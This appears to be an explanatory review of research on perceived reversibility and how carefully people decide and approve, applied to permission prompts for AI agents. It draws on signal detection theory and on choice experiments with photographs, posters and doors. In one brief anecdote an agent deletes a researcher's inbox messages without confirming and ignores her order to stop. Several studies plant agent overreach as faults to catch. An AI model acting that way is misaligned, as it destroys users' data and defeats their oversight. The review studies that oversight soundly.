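# Perceived reversibility and the care people take in deciding and approving

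## What is perceived reversibility, and how can care be measured?

Perceived reversibility is the extent to which a person making a decision believes its result can be undone. This belief may be wrong, and it may affect how carefully the person decides.

Suppose an AI agent tidying a user's laptop asks for permission to delete a folder of old reports, with a note that the folder can be restored for 30 days. The note may make the user more willing to allow the deletion, and it may also make her skip the list of files in the folder. These reactions look similar to an observer, but they have different consequences if the note is wrong.

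An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that takes a goal from a person and then chooses and carries out the steps itself. It acts by calling tools, which Yan (2026) describes in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* as operations that outside services provide, such as reading an email, transferring money or deleting a file. A permission prompt is the agent's request for a person's approval before it performs a single action. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They point out that these requests appear while the task is running and can concern commands the agent has chosen along the way.

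Unlike an ordinary instruction, a working confirmation prompt blocks the action until the person answers. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and kept going when she told it to stop.

### Belief and fact

Actual reversibility is how far the result can be undone, how much effort or money that takes, and how long it takes. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a preprint from a Singapore company, sets three conditions for restoring something exactly: a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever undoes the change already has the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A folder in the recycle bin on the user's own laptop will usually meet all three. A message to a customer fails the third,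 even if the sender can easily delete it.

"Undo" can also mean making amends without fully restoring the original state. A refund for a mistaken purchase doesn't put the buyer back exactly where she started, but she knows what she has lost and accepts the result. A prompt that reads "this can be undone" doesn't specify whether the original state would be restored or the user would only be compensated.

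Restoring a file can destroy later work. Waghmare and Sufi took files that an agent had edited, had a second writer change them, and then rolled each whole file back. In all eight cases, the original text returned and the second writer's work disappeared. They built these cases to test for this weakness, so the result shows that the loss can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. It is also hard to work out which actions are reversible. Sufi rated the reversibility of 148 tools that agents use, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. Only 75 of the ratings matched the pair's own draft registry, and 67 of the other 73 tools were rated harder to reverse than in the draft.

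People can be wrong in either direction about whether an action is reversible. A person may agonise over a deletion that last night's backup could undo, or approve one without much thought when nothing can undo it. Whether the deletion can actually be undone determines how bad a mistake would be for her, but only her belief about this can affect how carefully she checks while deciding.

### Choosing, operating and approving

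A shopper who buys a coat and keeps the receipt is choosing for herself. She knows what she wants, and a bad choice is one she later regrets. Someone who deletes a paragraph in a word processor is operating a tool. She knows what she means to do, and undo protects her mainly from slips and from wrong guesses about what a command does.

The user answering the permission prompt is approving a plan she did not write, like an editor approving a colleague's article, so she has to find out what the plan is before she can judge it. Her typical mistake is to let through a fault that someone or something else introduced.

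These differences matter because no experiment seems to have varied only whether people who approve an AI agent's actions believe they can be undone. The closest evidence comes largely from shoppers, software users and people who approve other people's work. How far a result from one role applies to another depends on how much the roles differ.

### What a researcher can count

Scrutiny is the effort a person puts into checking before deciding. Nobody can observe it directly, and each of the usual proxies has a weakness.

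The simplest measure of care is time. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated day in which an agent proposed 18 actions. Those who had to approve every action spent an average of 142 seconds on approvals over the whole day, or about eight seconds per action. That is long enough to read a sentence, but a slow reader can take as long as a careful one.

Researchers can also log what people open. In Yan's interface, a tool's technical name appeared only behind a "more info" icon; in the folder case, the equivalent is the list of files. A log can show that someone decided without opening the list, but not that someone who opened it read it.

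Counting the faults people find comes closer to measuring what matters, and researchers usually have to plant some faults to do it. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a study in which researchers added unnecessary types of data to 5 of the 20 permission questions. They also warned participants at every question that the agent might collect data it did not need, which probably made participants look harder than they would have outside the study.

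Asking people how careful they are is easy but less trustworthy. Of the practitioners who answered the permission questions in Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully. The same paper cites eye-tracking work that found a gap between how developers say they intend to review code and how they do.

The remaining measure is the approval rate, the share of requests that a reviewer approves. Software logs it automatically, so it is often the only measure available. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, which may be true, but it also acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. A perfectly attentive reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97%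 of them were safe.

Anthropic's better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary prompt, and 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. These are the company's own figures, published to support replacing manual approval with an automatic check, but a planted fault is a much more direct test than an approval rate. The announcement does not report how many harmless prompts the same testers blocked. That number is needed to judge how well they told dangerous commands from harmless ones, because a tester who blocked everything would also have caught every dangerous command.

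Yan avoids the problem by reporting decisions on both kinds of action. People who approved each action by hand blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task and allowed 94.1% of the required ones.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, turns that pair of numbers into two separate measures. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard account. Carried over to permission prompts, it runs like this. Every request arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Harmful requests arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap: some harmless commands look alarming and some harmful ones look dull. The reviewer blocks whatever exceeds a certain level of suspicion. That level is her criterion. Her sensitivity, written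 d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average harmful request and the average harmless one, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(share of harmful requests blocked) − z(share of harmless requests blocked)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve: 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84, and 20% becomes −0.84. A d′ of zero means she cannot tell harmful from harmless at all.

A reviewer who blocks 80% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones has a d′ of 0.84 + 0.84, or about 1.68. If she blocks only 50% of harmful requests once the prompts include a line saying that the action can be undone, whether she has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones depends on how many harmless ones she now blocks. The table shows two possibilities, along with her overall approval rate if 50 in every 1,000 requests are harmful.

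| | Harmful blocked | Harmless blocked | d′ | Criterion (standard deviations above the average harmless request) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the line appears | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.84 | 77.0% |
| Readier to approve | 50% | 4.6% | 1.68 | 1.68 | 93.1% |
| Distinguishes less well | 50% | 20% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 78.5% |

If she now blocks 4.6% of the harmless requests, d′ is unchanged. She can tell harmful requests from harmless ones as well as before, but she has to be more suspicious before she blocks a request. If she still blocks 20% of the harmless requests, her criterion is unchanged and d′ has halved, because harmful requests now seem less suspicious to her.

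In both cases, 25 of the 50 harmful requests get through, up from 10. But the approval rate rises by 16 points where her judgement is intact and by only 1.5 points where it has halved. Someone who watched only the approval rate would mistakenly worry more about the reviewer whose judgement is intact.

(Many researchers measure the criterion from the midpoint between the two averages instead, and call it c. On that scale the reviewer who distinguishes less well also appears to have shifted, from 0 to 0.42, because the midpoint has dropped while her own threshold has stayed where it was. It is safest to look at the two raw shares as well.)

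The overall share of correct answers is also an inadequate measure, because it can stay the same when d′ differs. The University of Birmingham's teaching notes, *Signal Detection Theory*, compare hit and false-alarm rates of 80% and 20%, like the reviewer's first pair, with rates of 98% and 38%. Both pairs give 80% correct, but d′ is 1.68 for the first and 2.36 for the second.

In Yan's study, people who approved actions by hand blocked 59.6% of overreach and 5.9% of required actions, which gives a d′ of roughly 1.8. The figure is rough because it comes from group averages, and it depends on what counts as a fault. Yan counted anything beyond the assigned task, including a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 people allowed. Many of them may have understood the request and not minded. The d′ for Anthropic's testers could vary widely depending on how many harmless prompts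 they blocked. It would be about 0.8 if they blocked 3% and zero if they blocked 13.6%.

The distinction matters in practice in other fields. Stanislaw and Todorov describe factory inspectors who catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their criterion changes. That finding has led to remedies that would not work if the inspectors' sensitivity were falling instead. In jury studies, how a judge defines reasonable doubt changes how willing jurors are to convict, but not how well they tell guilty from innocent defendants.

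*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the same theory to people who oversee AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Sterz and colleagues, 2026) adds that overseers have to notice the relevant cues before they can weigh them, and that a poor interface, too little time or weak motivation can each make this harder.

d′ is independent of the criterion only if suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for both kinds of request, and Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal spread particularly doubtful. Researchers cannot test that assumption with allow-or-deny answers, but they can with graded ones, such as the four-point scale from "definitely safe" to "definitely suspicious" that *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age* describes for 40 emails. In studies of permission prompts, people who approve nearly everything will often never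 block a harmless request, and they have no finite d′ until the researcher applies a correction.

### Two explanations to tell apart

One hypothesis is that the line under the folder request makes reviewers more willing to approve. They would understand the request as well as before but need stronger grounds to block it. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* notes that observers can shift their criterion to suit the payoffs of right and wrong answers. Such a shift would be unsurprising here, since a mistake that can be undone does less harm. If the hypothesis is right, reviewers should block fewer requests of both kinds while d′ stays the same.

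The other hypothesis is that they look less closely. They should then spend less time, leave the file list closed, and show a lower d′. Both hypotheses could be true. No single measure is enough to establish that people look less closely. If they spend less time but d′ doesn't fall, the checks they skipped were contributing little. The requests may just have been harder if d′ falls but time doesn't. A clean test would randomly assign people to see the line or not, and give both groups the same harmful and harmless requests.

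The difference between the hypotheses matters most when the line saying an action can be undone is false. It can be sensible to approve an action more readily when a mistake would do less harm, and how much checking it deserves then depends on weighing that harm against the effort of checking. But a reviewer who has stopped looking can't notice that the folder is on a shared drive with no recycle bin.

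## Why do people prefer choices they can change, and how do they feel about them afterwards?

People generally prefer a choice they can change to one they can't, but they often end up less pleased with it. Psychologists have mostly studied this by letting people choose things for themselves and later asking how they feel about what they chose.

People understandably prefer choices they can change, since a shopper who can exchange a coat loses less by buying the wrong one. Leiden University's *Choice-related stress and uncertainty*, the outline of a research project on reversible decisions, attributes the preference to an assumption that people make better decisions when they can revise them. Leiden Psychology Blog's *Does the option to reverse a decision really make us happy?*, by one of the researchers in the field, adds that the option gives people a sense of freedom and security. Employers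 offer temporary contracts before permanent ones, and shoppers pay full price for goods they can return rather than buy cheaper sale goods that they can't.

Paying extra for the option to change a choice can be sensible. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, give the example of a car buyer, who learns a lot about owning a car by driving it for a few days. But they argue that keeping the option open has a drawback that people don't foresee.

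### Coming to terms with an outcome

Gilbert and Ebert suggest that people disappointed by an outcome first try to change it, and try to change how they feel about it only if that fails. For example, someone bored by a date finds another one, while someone bored by a spouse is more likely to focus on the spouse's kindness. Gilbert and Ebert call the many ways people make the best of things the "psychological immune system".

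If people start adjusting to an outcome only once it is fixed, being able to reverse it will delay that adjustment. Suppose two people buy the same cramped sports car, and only one of them can return it. The buyer who can't return it gets used to the size and may even come to enjoy it. The other keeps asking whether the size is a reason to take the car back. Even if she keeps it, she has spent the whole refund period looking for faults, and she may never stop noticing them.

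People don't foresee this because they overlook their ability to adjust. In an earlier experiment by Gilbert and colleagues, participants who received unflattering personality feedback felt less upset when it came from a computer than when it came from a clinician, presumably because they found the computer easier to dismiss. Other participants, who only predicted their reactions, expected to feel equally bad in both cases. People who overlook this adjustment will notice the benefits of being able to change a choice but not the drawbacks.

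Lower satisfaction with changeable choices would not by itself confirm this account. Gilbert and Ebert acknowledge that the older theory of cognitive dissonance, in which people bring their attitudes into line with what they have done, could explain a difference in either direction. People might adjust less to a changeable outcome because they are less sure it will last, or more because they chose it and then chose it again by not changing it. So Gilbert and Ebert put more weight on whether people can predict the effect.

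### Photographs and posters

Gilbert and Ebert recruited 64 Harvard undergraduates for a free photography course. Each student took 12 pictures of things that mattered to them at Harvard and learned to make large prints of two. The experimenter then asked for one of the prints, supposedly for the project's files in England. He or she told some students that the print would be posted straight away and that their choice was final. The other students were told that the print would be kept for a few days, that they could swap it for the other one in that time, and that the experimenter would phone before posting it.

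Before choosing, all the students compared the two prints on a 17-point scale, so the researchers could see how each student's preference changed. After choosing, some students predicted how much they would prefer their chosen print to the other one four days later. The rest answered an emailed questionnaire about three days later, while they could still swap prints.

The students who made predictions expected the swap offer to make no difference. Among those who lived with their choice, preference for the kept print grew more when the choice was final (F(1, 22) = 5.68, p = .03, r = .45). A gap at least that large would turn up about 3% of the time if the offer had no effect. The effect size r runs from 0 to 1, and .45 is large for a psychology experiment. But with only 24 students, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about .06 to .72.

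The students answered again after the swap offer had expired, on average 11 days after the darkroom session. Their preferences had barely changed since the first questionnaire. Students whose choice was final still seemed to have gained more relative to their starting point, though the evidence was weaker (p = .06).

"Less satisfied" here means that students had a weaker preference for one print over the other. They showed no sign of minding the offer to swap. Asked whether they would rather have been in the other group, both groups gave nearly the same answer (4.75 with the offer and 4.58 without it, on a nine-point scale). Only one student swapped, and the researchers left that student out of the analysis. This kept the groups comparable, but it means the results include no one who used the option.

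Gilbert and Ebert consider the study's main limitation to be that the students knew before choosing whether they could swap. Those with a final choice may have chosen more carefully and picked a print they kept liking. For understanding how carefully people approve things, that possibility matters more than how the students felt later. Gilbert and Ebert needed to rule it out as an explanation, and their next experiment did so without measuring how carefully people chose.

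In that experiment, sixty students, paid $5 each, ranked nine art posters by painters such as Monet and Van Gogh. The experimenter then pretended that she happened to have spare copies of the posters each student had ranked third and fourth, and let the student choose one to take home. Only after the student had chosen did she say either that the poster could be exchanged at any time in the next month or that the choice was final. Half of the students then predicted how they would rank the posters in 15 minutes. The others spent those 15 minutes writing about the posters and then ranked them again.

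Students whose choice was final ranked their own poster higher than before (p = .04), while students who could exchange theirs ranked it about the same (p = .76). The difference between the groups barely reached statistical significance (F(1, 27) = 4.29, p = .05, r = .37), and once again the students making predictions did not expect it.

Careful choosing can't explain this result, because everyone chose before they learned whether they could exchange their poster. The rankings were noisy, though, because 22 of the 60 students picked the poster they had just ranked lower. Gilbert and Ebert suggest that these students had no strong preference or had other reasons, such as planning to give the poster to a roommate. A poster may also rise in a second ranking because picking it reflects a liking that the first ranking missed. That would affect both groups equally, so it shouldn't produce a difference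 between them.

Gilbert and Ebert described the poster experiment to 89 students outside campus dining halls and asked which version they would rather take part in. Fifty-nine (66.3%) wanted the one that allowed exchanges, and 75 (84.3%) thought the average student would want it. Most students therefore preferred the version that had left participants less attached to their posters. A third did not, even though the right to exchange would have been free.

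The evidence that people prefer choices they can change is stronger than the evidence that they are dissatisfied with them later. The latter comes from two experiments with 53 students in total, with p-values of .03 and .05. Effects found in samples this small often shrink when other researchers repeat the experiment. Gilbert and Ebert don't claim that keeping a choice reversible is always a mistake. Someone who has to choose a job or a place to live with little information may be much better off if they can change their mind.

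### What happens while a decision is open

Bullens, van Harreveld and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam then studied what people think about while they can still change a decision. They started from the idea, drawn from research on goals, that an unfinished task stays active in the mind until the person completes it. A decision that is still open might stay active in the same way.

*Keeping one's options open* (2011) describes two experiments. In one, while people could still change their decision, ideas related to it came to mind more readily than neutral ideas. In the other, people who had made a reversible decision had less working memory available (they could hold and use less information at once) and felt more regret than those whose decision was final. From their analysis, the researchers attributed the regret to the reduced working memory. This is the least secure of their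 conclusions, because they assigned people to reversible or final decisions but did not control how much working memory people had. Something else, such as doubt, could have caused both the regret and the drop in working memory.

This seems to conflict with the photography experiment, where students reported thinking about their prints almost equally with the swap offer (an average of 5.45 out of 9) and without it (5.25). The results could both be right, because an idea can be ready to come to mind without the person dwelling on it, and people may not remember accurately what they thought about over three days. But the photography result is evidence against the simple view that people consciously mull over every choice they can still change.

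People also seem to have different thoughts after the two kinds of decision. *Reversible decisions* (2013) found in three studies that after a final decision, people more readily thought of the merits of what they had chosen and the faults of what they had turned down. After a reversible one, they tended to think more readily of the faults of their choice and the merits of the alternative. The writer on Leiden Psychology Blog had the same experience on a skiing holiday, when the skis, bought in a sale and not returnable, seemed perfect, but the boots, which the shop would exchange, seemed a little small all week.

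Gilbert and Ebert proposed that being able to change a choice stops people from growing to like what they have. The Amsterdam results suggest that it may also lead them to look for faults in it.

Reversibility may also affect motivation. Psychologists distinguish a promotion focus, in which people mainly pursue gains, from a prevention focus, in which they mainly guard against losses. *How decision reversibility affects motivation* (2014) reports five studies in which researchers made a decision reversible or irreversible. To detect either focus, they measured whether people preferred to approach good results or avoid bad ones, how they traded speed against accuracy, whether they reacted faster to whole patterns or to details, and which product features they liked. They also tested whether people felt better about a decision when its reversibility suited their usual focus. The results "generally"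 supported the idea that reversible decisions strengthen a prevention focus more than a promotion focus.

This result is surprising if one expects an undo option to make people careless. Researchers usually associate a prevention focus with favoring accuracy over speed, so people who have just made a reversible decision might be more cautious in what they do next. This does not mean they were cautious when making the decision.

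In their review, *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility* (2016), Bullens and van Harreveld write that earlier research had "unequivocally" found lower satisfaction and more regret after reversible decisions. That is a strong word given how little research there was. Three years earlier, Bullens had noted in a doctoral thesis, *Having second thoughts* (2013), that very few studies had examined the consequences of reversibility. The Amsterdam group ran new kinds of experiment to find out why reversible choices disappoint. The results lend some support to the general idea, but the experiments did not exactly repeat the photography or poster studies and can't show how large the effects in those studies are.

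The experiments show at most that people feel worse about comparable outcomes when they can change their decision. A student who likes her poster a little less still has the same poster. Some descriptions of this work also confuse satisfaction with the quality of the outcome. For example, according to the outline from Leiden University, people expect reversible decisions to turn out better when the opposite seems to be true.

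### People who do change their minds

Few people seem to change their choice when they can. There was a single swap in the photography experiment, and the post on Leiden Psychology Blog describes a general reluctance to switch. The post suggests that people already feel they own what they chose, so exchanging it feels like a loss.

University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Online dating study shows too many choices can lead to dissatisfaction* describes an experiment by D'Angelo and Toma with 152 undergraduates. According to Pulse Ghana (2024), the students picked a potential date from either 6 or 24 profiles and said a week later how satisfied they were. Those who had picked from 24 were less satisfied. The least satisfied were those who had picked from 24 and could still change their selection, and they were also the most likely to choose someone new.

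This fits Gilbert and Ebert's findings but supports them only weakly, because the reported comparison is with students who saw the smaller set, and a large set lowered satisfaction anyway. Isolating the effect of reversibility would require comparing students who saw the same number of profiles and differed only in whether they could change their pick.

Changing a decision may not cure the dissatisfaction. Kirkebøen, whose work Science Norway reports, found more regret among people who had changed their minds, and differences in outcomes did not explain this. He suggests that because these people once held a specific alternative and gave it up, they can easily imagine it going better. He also thinks they have probably compared more options than people who stick with their original choice. If so, some of the regret may come from how they decide, and they might have felt it even without switching.

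### Paying to keep a door open

In *Keeping Doors Open*, Shin and Ariely (2004) used a computer game played for real money to measure how much people would give up for an arrangement they prefer, which asking them about their preference doesn't reveal. The player sees three doors, each leading to a room. Every click inside a room pays a small random amount. Moving to another room uses up a click and pays nothing, and the game ends when the clicks run out.

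In one version, all three doors stayed available. In the other, each click shrank the doors to the other two rooms by a fifteenth of their original width, and a door the player had ignored for 15 clicks disappeared for good. One click on a shrinking door restored it to full size.

In the first experiment, 157 people had 100 clicks each. Those with disappearing doors switched rooms 16.7 times on average, compared with 7.5 times for those with permanent doors. Every room paid an average of 3 cents a click, so staying in one room would have earned the most. Players with disappearing doors gave up 14% of their possible earnings by switching, and the others gave up 8%.

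The players did not know that the rooms paid the same, so some of this switching could have been sensible exploration. In a second experiment, Shin and Ariely let some players practise first and told others that the averages were equal. Disappearing doors still led to more switching. Some players switched to another room, clicked once and switched back, using three clicks to get one new piece of information. This was uncommon, but it happened about five times as often when doors could disappear (0.36 times per player against 0.07). In a third experiment, charging some players an extra 3 cents per switch didn't remove the difference.

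The fourth experiment is the closest to an undo function. Shin and Ariely gave some players a button that brought back a door after it disappeared, at a cost of 0, 6 or 30 cents. They also gave the rooms different average payouts, so players had a good reason to let the worst door disappear.

| What happened to a neglected door | Average number of switches |
|---|---|
| It stayed | 6.06 |
| It disappeared for good | 12.76 |
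| It disappeared, and the player could restore it for free | 10.38 |
| It disappeared, and the player could restore it for 6 cents | 13.00 |
| It disappeared, and the player could restore it for 30 cents | 12.12 |

Players who could press a button to restore a door for free lost nothing when it disappeared, but they still switched far more often than players whose doors were permanent (p = .016). Shin and Ariely conclude that people were mainly trying to avoid the unpleasantness of losing a door. If they had only wanted to keep their future choices open, the free button would have been enough.

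The data fit that reading but don't rule out some effect of the button. Players with free restoration switched a little less than players whose doors disappeared for good, by about a third of the gap in switching between permanent and disappearing doors. With only about 20 players in each group, that difference could be chance or a real effect too small for the experiment to detect.

The result suggests that people may not relax as soon as they learn they can undo something. A user who reads that her folder of old reports can be restored for 30 days may still not want to lose it. Her situation differs from the game, where players watched the doors shrink with each click and could feel the loss approaching, whereas an approver usually reads one line and moves on. However, when Shin and Ariely varied how conspicuous the shrinking was in a separate test, they saw no effect on what players did.

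### From choosing to approving

If approvers share the general preference for reversible choices, they will probably approve more requests when a prompt mentions undo. These experiments can't show whether approvers would also get worse at spotting harmful requests, because none of them gave people anything harmful to catch.

The experiments also measured feelings, regret and working memory only after the choice, so they do not show whether people deliberate less before making a choice they can change. In the poster experiment, people did not know they could exchange their poster until they had chosen it.

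An approver also differs from a student choosing between two posters. The alternative to approving the deletion is usually just to leave the folder where it is, so she has no second appealing option to wish she had chosen. She may feel little need to defend the plan, since it isn't hers. She may also be answering many requests in a row, whereas the students made one choice and had minutes or days to live with it.

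The students' failure to predict the effect probably carries over better to approvers. Students did not foresee how being able to change their choice would affect how much they liked it, and those who could change it seemed not to notice the effect. Approvers who are asked in a survey whether an undo button would make them less careful may therefore give sincere but wrong answers.

Satisfaction is a poor goal for an approver, because someone who is content with a decision is less likely to notice what was wrong with it. The post on Leiden Psychology Blog advises readers to finalise their decisions quickly and be happy, which may be good advice for purchases such as ski boots. If reversible decisions do make people focus on the faults of what they chose, the discomfort could help an approver. A user who let the agent delete the folder might watch for a missing report and restore it within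 the 30 days. This later monitoring could make up for a light check at the start, but if the note was false and the deletion was permanent, she would notice the problem and be unable to fix it.

If every approval she can still reverse takes up a little of her working memory, she may have less attention left for the next prompt by the end of a long session. This is a guess based on an experiment on individual decisions, and a routine approval may not stay on her mind at all.

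There seems to be no direct test of whether approvers go back to check an action more often when they believe they can undo it. The nearest work is a set of older experiments by Lowe and Steiner (1968) and Frey (1981), cited by Gilbert and Ebert, on the information people prefer to see after reversible and irreversible decisions. Those experiments concern people's interest in reading about a decision, which differs from inspecting what an agent has done. Researchers could test this directly by planting a fault that becomes visible only after approval, then logging whether people who saw a truthful undo note go back to look more often than people who didn't, and whether they do so in time.

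## Do people think less before a choice they can change?

People probably think less before a choice they can change, but much of the evidence is about how much thought they say such a choice deserves. The most direct evidence that they spend less time deciding comes from shoppers ordering goods they could return.

Gilbert and Ebert suspected such an effect in their photography experiment but didn't test for it. A theory from the 1970s predicts it.

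### Weighing effort against being right

Beach and Mitchell (1978), in *A Contingency Model for the Selection of Decision Strategies*, proposed that people look for the decision method that requires the least investment and still gives a satisfactory answer. Which method this is depends on the problem, the setting and the person.

*The Effect of Decision Task Characteristics on Decision Behavior* (Huffman, 1978) tests the model as part of the same research programme and explains it. In the model, people have strategies that take different amounts of effort. The quickest are habits, coin flips and rules such as "better safe than sorry". It takes more effort to think a decision through in one's head, for instance by imagining how each option would turn out. The most laborious strategies involve using a tool, such as a calculator or a written decision tree, to work out the probability and value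 of each outcome.

How likely a strategy is to give the right answer depends on the problem, since an unfamiliar or complex one is harder to get right. How much it matters to be right depends on the setting:

demand of the setting = w₁ × irreversibility + w₂ × significance + w₃ × accountability

Significance is how much hangs on the decision, accountability is whether the decision maker will have to justify it, and each w is a weight showing how much that factor counts. As the total rises, being right becomes more valuable. People then choose the strategy with the greatest expected net gain, a step that *Problem solving strategies* (1978) develops further:

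net gain = (chance of being right × value of being right) − cost of the effort

In an example with invented numbers, a user's agent asks to delete a folder of old reports. Glancing at the request takes her 1 unit of effort and gives her a 90% chance of answering correctly. Reading the list of files takes 5 units and gives her a 98% chance. If the deletion is permanent and a correct answer is worth 100 units, she does better to read the list (98 − 5 = 93, against 90 − 1 = 89). If she can restore the folder and a correct answer is worth only 20 units, she does better to glance (18 − 1 = 17, against 19.6 − 5 = 14.6). The two options are equal when a correct answer is worth 50 units, because the 8 extra percentage points of accuracy are then worth exactly the 4 extra units of effort.

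In this model, learning that a deletion can be undone changes what a user does only if it lowers the value of being right below the point where she switches from reading the list to glancing at it. A user who would have glanced anyway still glances, and one who finds the list very easy to read still reads it. An experiment could therefore find no effect of reversibility in one setting without refuting the model.

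The model also includes limits unrelated to reversibility. People who lack time or money can't use the laborious strategies, however valuable it is to be right. People also differ in which strategies they know. A user who can't read the command that an agent wants to run can't check it carefully, even if she knows that the result is permanent.

People needn't do this arithmetic consciously. *Contingent Decision Behavior* (Payne, 1982) compares several explanations of why people decide differently in different situations. In one, people follow stored rules that apply automatically when certain conditions hold. An approver who has learned the rule "if I can undo it, approve it" might never consider what is in the folder, whereas one who weighs effort against harm might open the file list when the folder looks important enough, even if she can restore it. Payne thinks the cost-benefit explanation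 has strong support but notes that researchers have trouble measuring effort and error. Without those measurements, it is hard to predict when a particular person will switch from one way of deciding to another.

### How much thought people say a decision deserves

In Huffman's first experiment, 40 students at the University of Washington read eight business scenarios and imagined making the decision in each, such as whether to buy out a competitor or which of two employees to lay off. They could change the decision later in half of the scenarios, but not in the other half. The students then rated how much time, effort and analysis each decision needed, on 100-point scales.

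| Average rating | Reversible decision | Irreversible decision |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | 56.0 | 64.6 |
| Effort needed | 59.3 | 66.5 |
| Analysis needed | 61.2 | 66.6 |

All three differences were statistically significant, though none was larger than nine points. The students also rated how appropriate each kind of strategy was, and reversibility made no significant difference to those ratings. Many of the students Huffman talked to thought a rule of thumb was wrong for any business decision, so they were considering only two of the three strategies.

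In Huffman's second experiment, 50 business students at the University of Hawaii read 64 bare descriptions of someone else's decision instead of stories. Each description had ticks to show whether the decision was familiar, complex, reversible, significant and so on. The students' ratings of how valuable it was to be right averaged 4.16 out of 6 for irreversible decisions and 3.49 for reversible ones. Irreversibility accounted for about 6% of the variation in these ratings, while significance and accountability accounted for 18% each.

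The descriptions also varied in the decision maker's strategy, which was either formal (listing and scoring the possible outcomes) or informal (imagining them). For irreversible decisions, the students thought the formal strategy more appropriate, rating it 12.91 on a scale of about 20 points, against 10.01 for the informal one. Judging from Huffman's statistics, they rated the two strategies almost equally for reversible decisions. The students apparently saw nothing wrong with analysing a reversible decision carefully, but thought an informal method would do just as well. Complexity mattered more than reversibility, with the formal strategy rated 5.6 points higher than the informal one when the problem was complex.

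The formula adds irreversibility to significance. Multiplying them would make more sense, because being able to undo a trivial action is worth very little. But Huffman's students seem to have added them when rating the value of being right, since irreversibility raised their ratings by about as much for insignificant decisions as for significant ones. If approvers think the same way, an undo note might relax them as much about a folder of signed contracts as about a folder of old screenshots. This inference is tentative because the students rated abstract cases, and a six-point scale may be too short to show multiplication clearly.

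McAllister, Mitchell and Beach tested the model in three experiments in the late 1970s. Participants read descriptions of decision problems and chose strategies for them, some more analytic than others. The problems varied in whether the decision was significant, whether it was reversible and whether the decision maker was accountable, in all eight combinations. Huffman reports that two of the experiments used full-time managers who were accustomed to business decisions, and that the third, with business students, gave the weakest results. In the experiment most like Huffman's, accountability explained 17% of the variation in how demanding the situation seemed, significance 15% and irreversibility 10%.

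Huffman contrasts that 10% with a figure of zero from the second Hawaii task, but the zero is an average of two opposite effects. Irreversibility raised the students' ratings of formal strategies and lowered their ratings of informal ones by about the same amount, so the zero doesn't show that they were indifferent to reversibility. The managers' results suggest that the effect isn't limited to undergraduates, but irreversibility was the weakest of the three influences in both studies.

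All of these experiments measured what people said about a decision or which strategy they picked for it, but none measured how long anyone spent deciding or how much they read. Huffman acknowledges that the tasks may not have seemed real, and that students only read about being accountable and never had to justify a decision to anyone. The design may also have made reversibility unusually prominent, because each student in the second experiment rated 32 reversible and 32 irreversible decisions in one booklet. A user looking at a single permission prompt has no irreversible version to compare it with.

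People may also say that a decision deserves more time without giving it more, just as developers don't always review code the way they say they intend to. They may not know how much reversibility influences their judgement. In a third experiment, Huffman asked another 50 students to divide 100 points among irreversibility, significance and accountability according to their importance, and the students gave each almost the same number. But in the second experiment, irreversibility had affected the judged value of being right only a third as much as either significance or accountability had.

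Marcy (1990) worked from the same model in *Accountability of the Decision Maker* but came closer to measuring deliberation, by recording how people searched for information before responding. The experiment varied accountability and whether people rated the options or chose between them. The same method would work for reversibility if the experimenter told some participants that they could change their answer later.

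### Looking things up before and after choosing

Some experiments have varied whether people could change a choice, then looked at what information they wanted after making it. Because these experiments measured interest in information after the choice, they are not evidence about how much people think beforehand.

This work, including Lowe and Steiner's experiment and a later one by Frey (1981), comes out of research on cognitive dissonance. Frey found that people more strongly preferred information supporting their choice when the choice was final. This fits the idea that people start to justify an outcome once they are stuck with it. The finding doesn't show whether they were more careful before choosing, and extra reading after a final choice may be a search for reassurance.

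Frey and colleagues (1984) used instructions that they say matched the 1981 ones. Participants whose decision was irreversible also heard the instruction "Make a good decision". If those participants had thought harder before deciding, that instruction alone could have been the reason.

Fischer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2008) found that the information people preferred after making a choice depended on how much they were offered. When there were more than two pieces, people went by the quality they expected and preferred information that agreed with their decision. When there were only two, they paid more attention to which side each piece supported and preferred the one that disagreed. How people choose from a list of ten articles may therefore be a poor guide to what they do with a single "more info" link.

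Before a choice, people may not tend to look for information that favours the option they already prefer. They showed no such tendency in three studies described in *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation*, and most said they were aiming for a balance of positive and negative information. However, they interpreted what they found in favour of their preferred option, both before and after the choice.

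These three studies were about preference rather than reversibility, but they show another weakness in counting the items people open. A user who expects to approve the deletion might read the whole file list and still assume that a file with an unfamiliar name is probably unimportant.

### Ordering now and deciding later

Return policies let shoppers reverse a purchase. They matter most when people buy from a catalogue or online, because shoppers first decide whether to order and then, when the parcel arrives, whether to keep the item. In *Remote purchase environments*, Wood (2001) studied how lenient return policies affect these two decisions.

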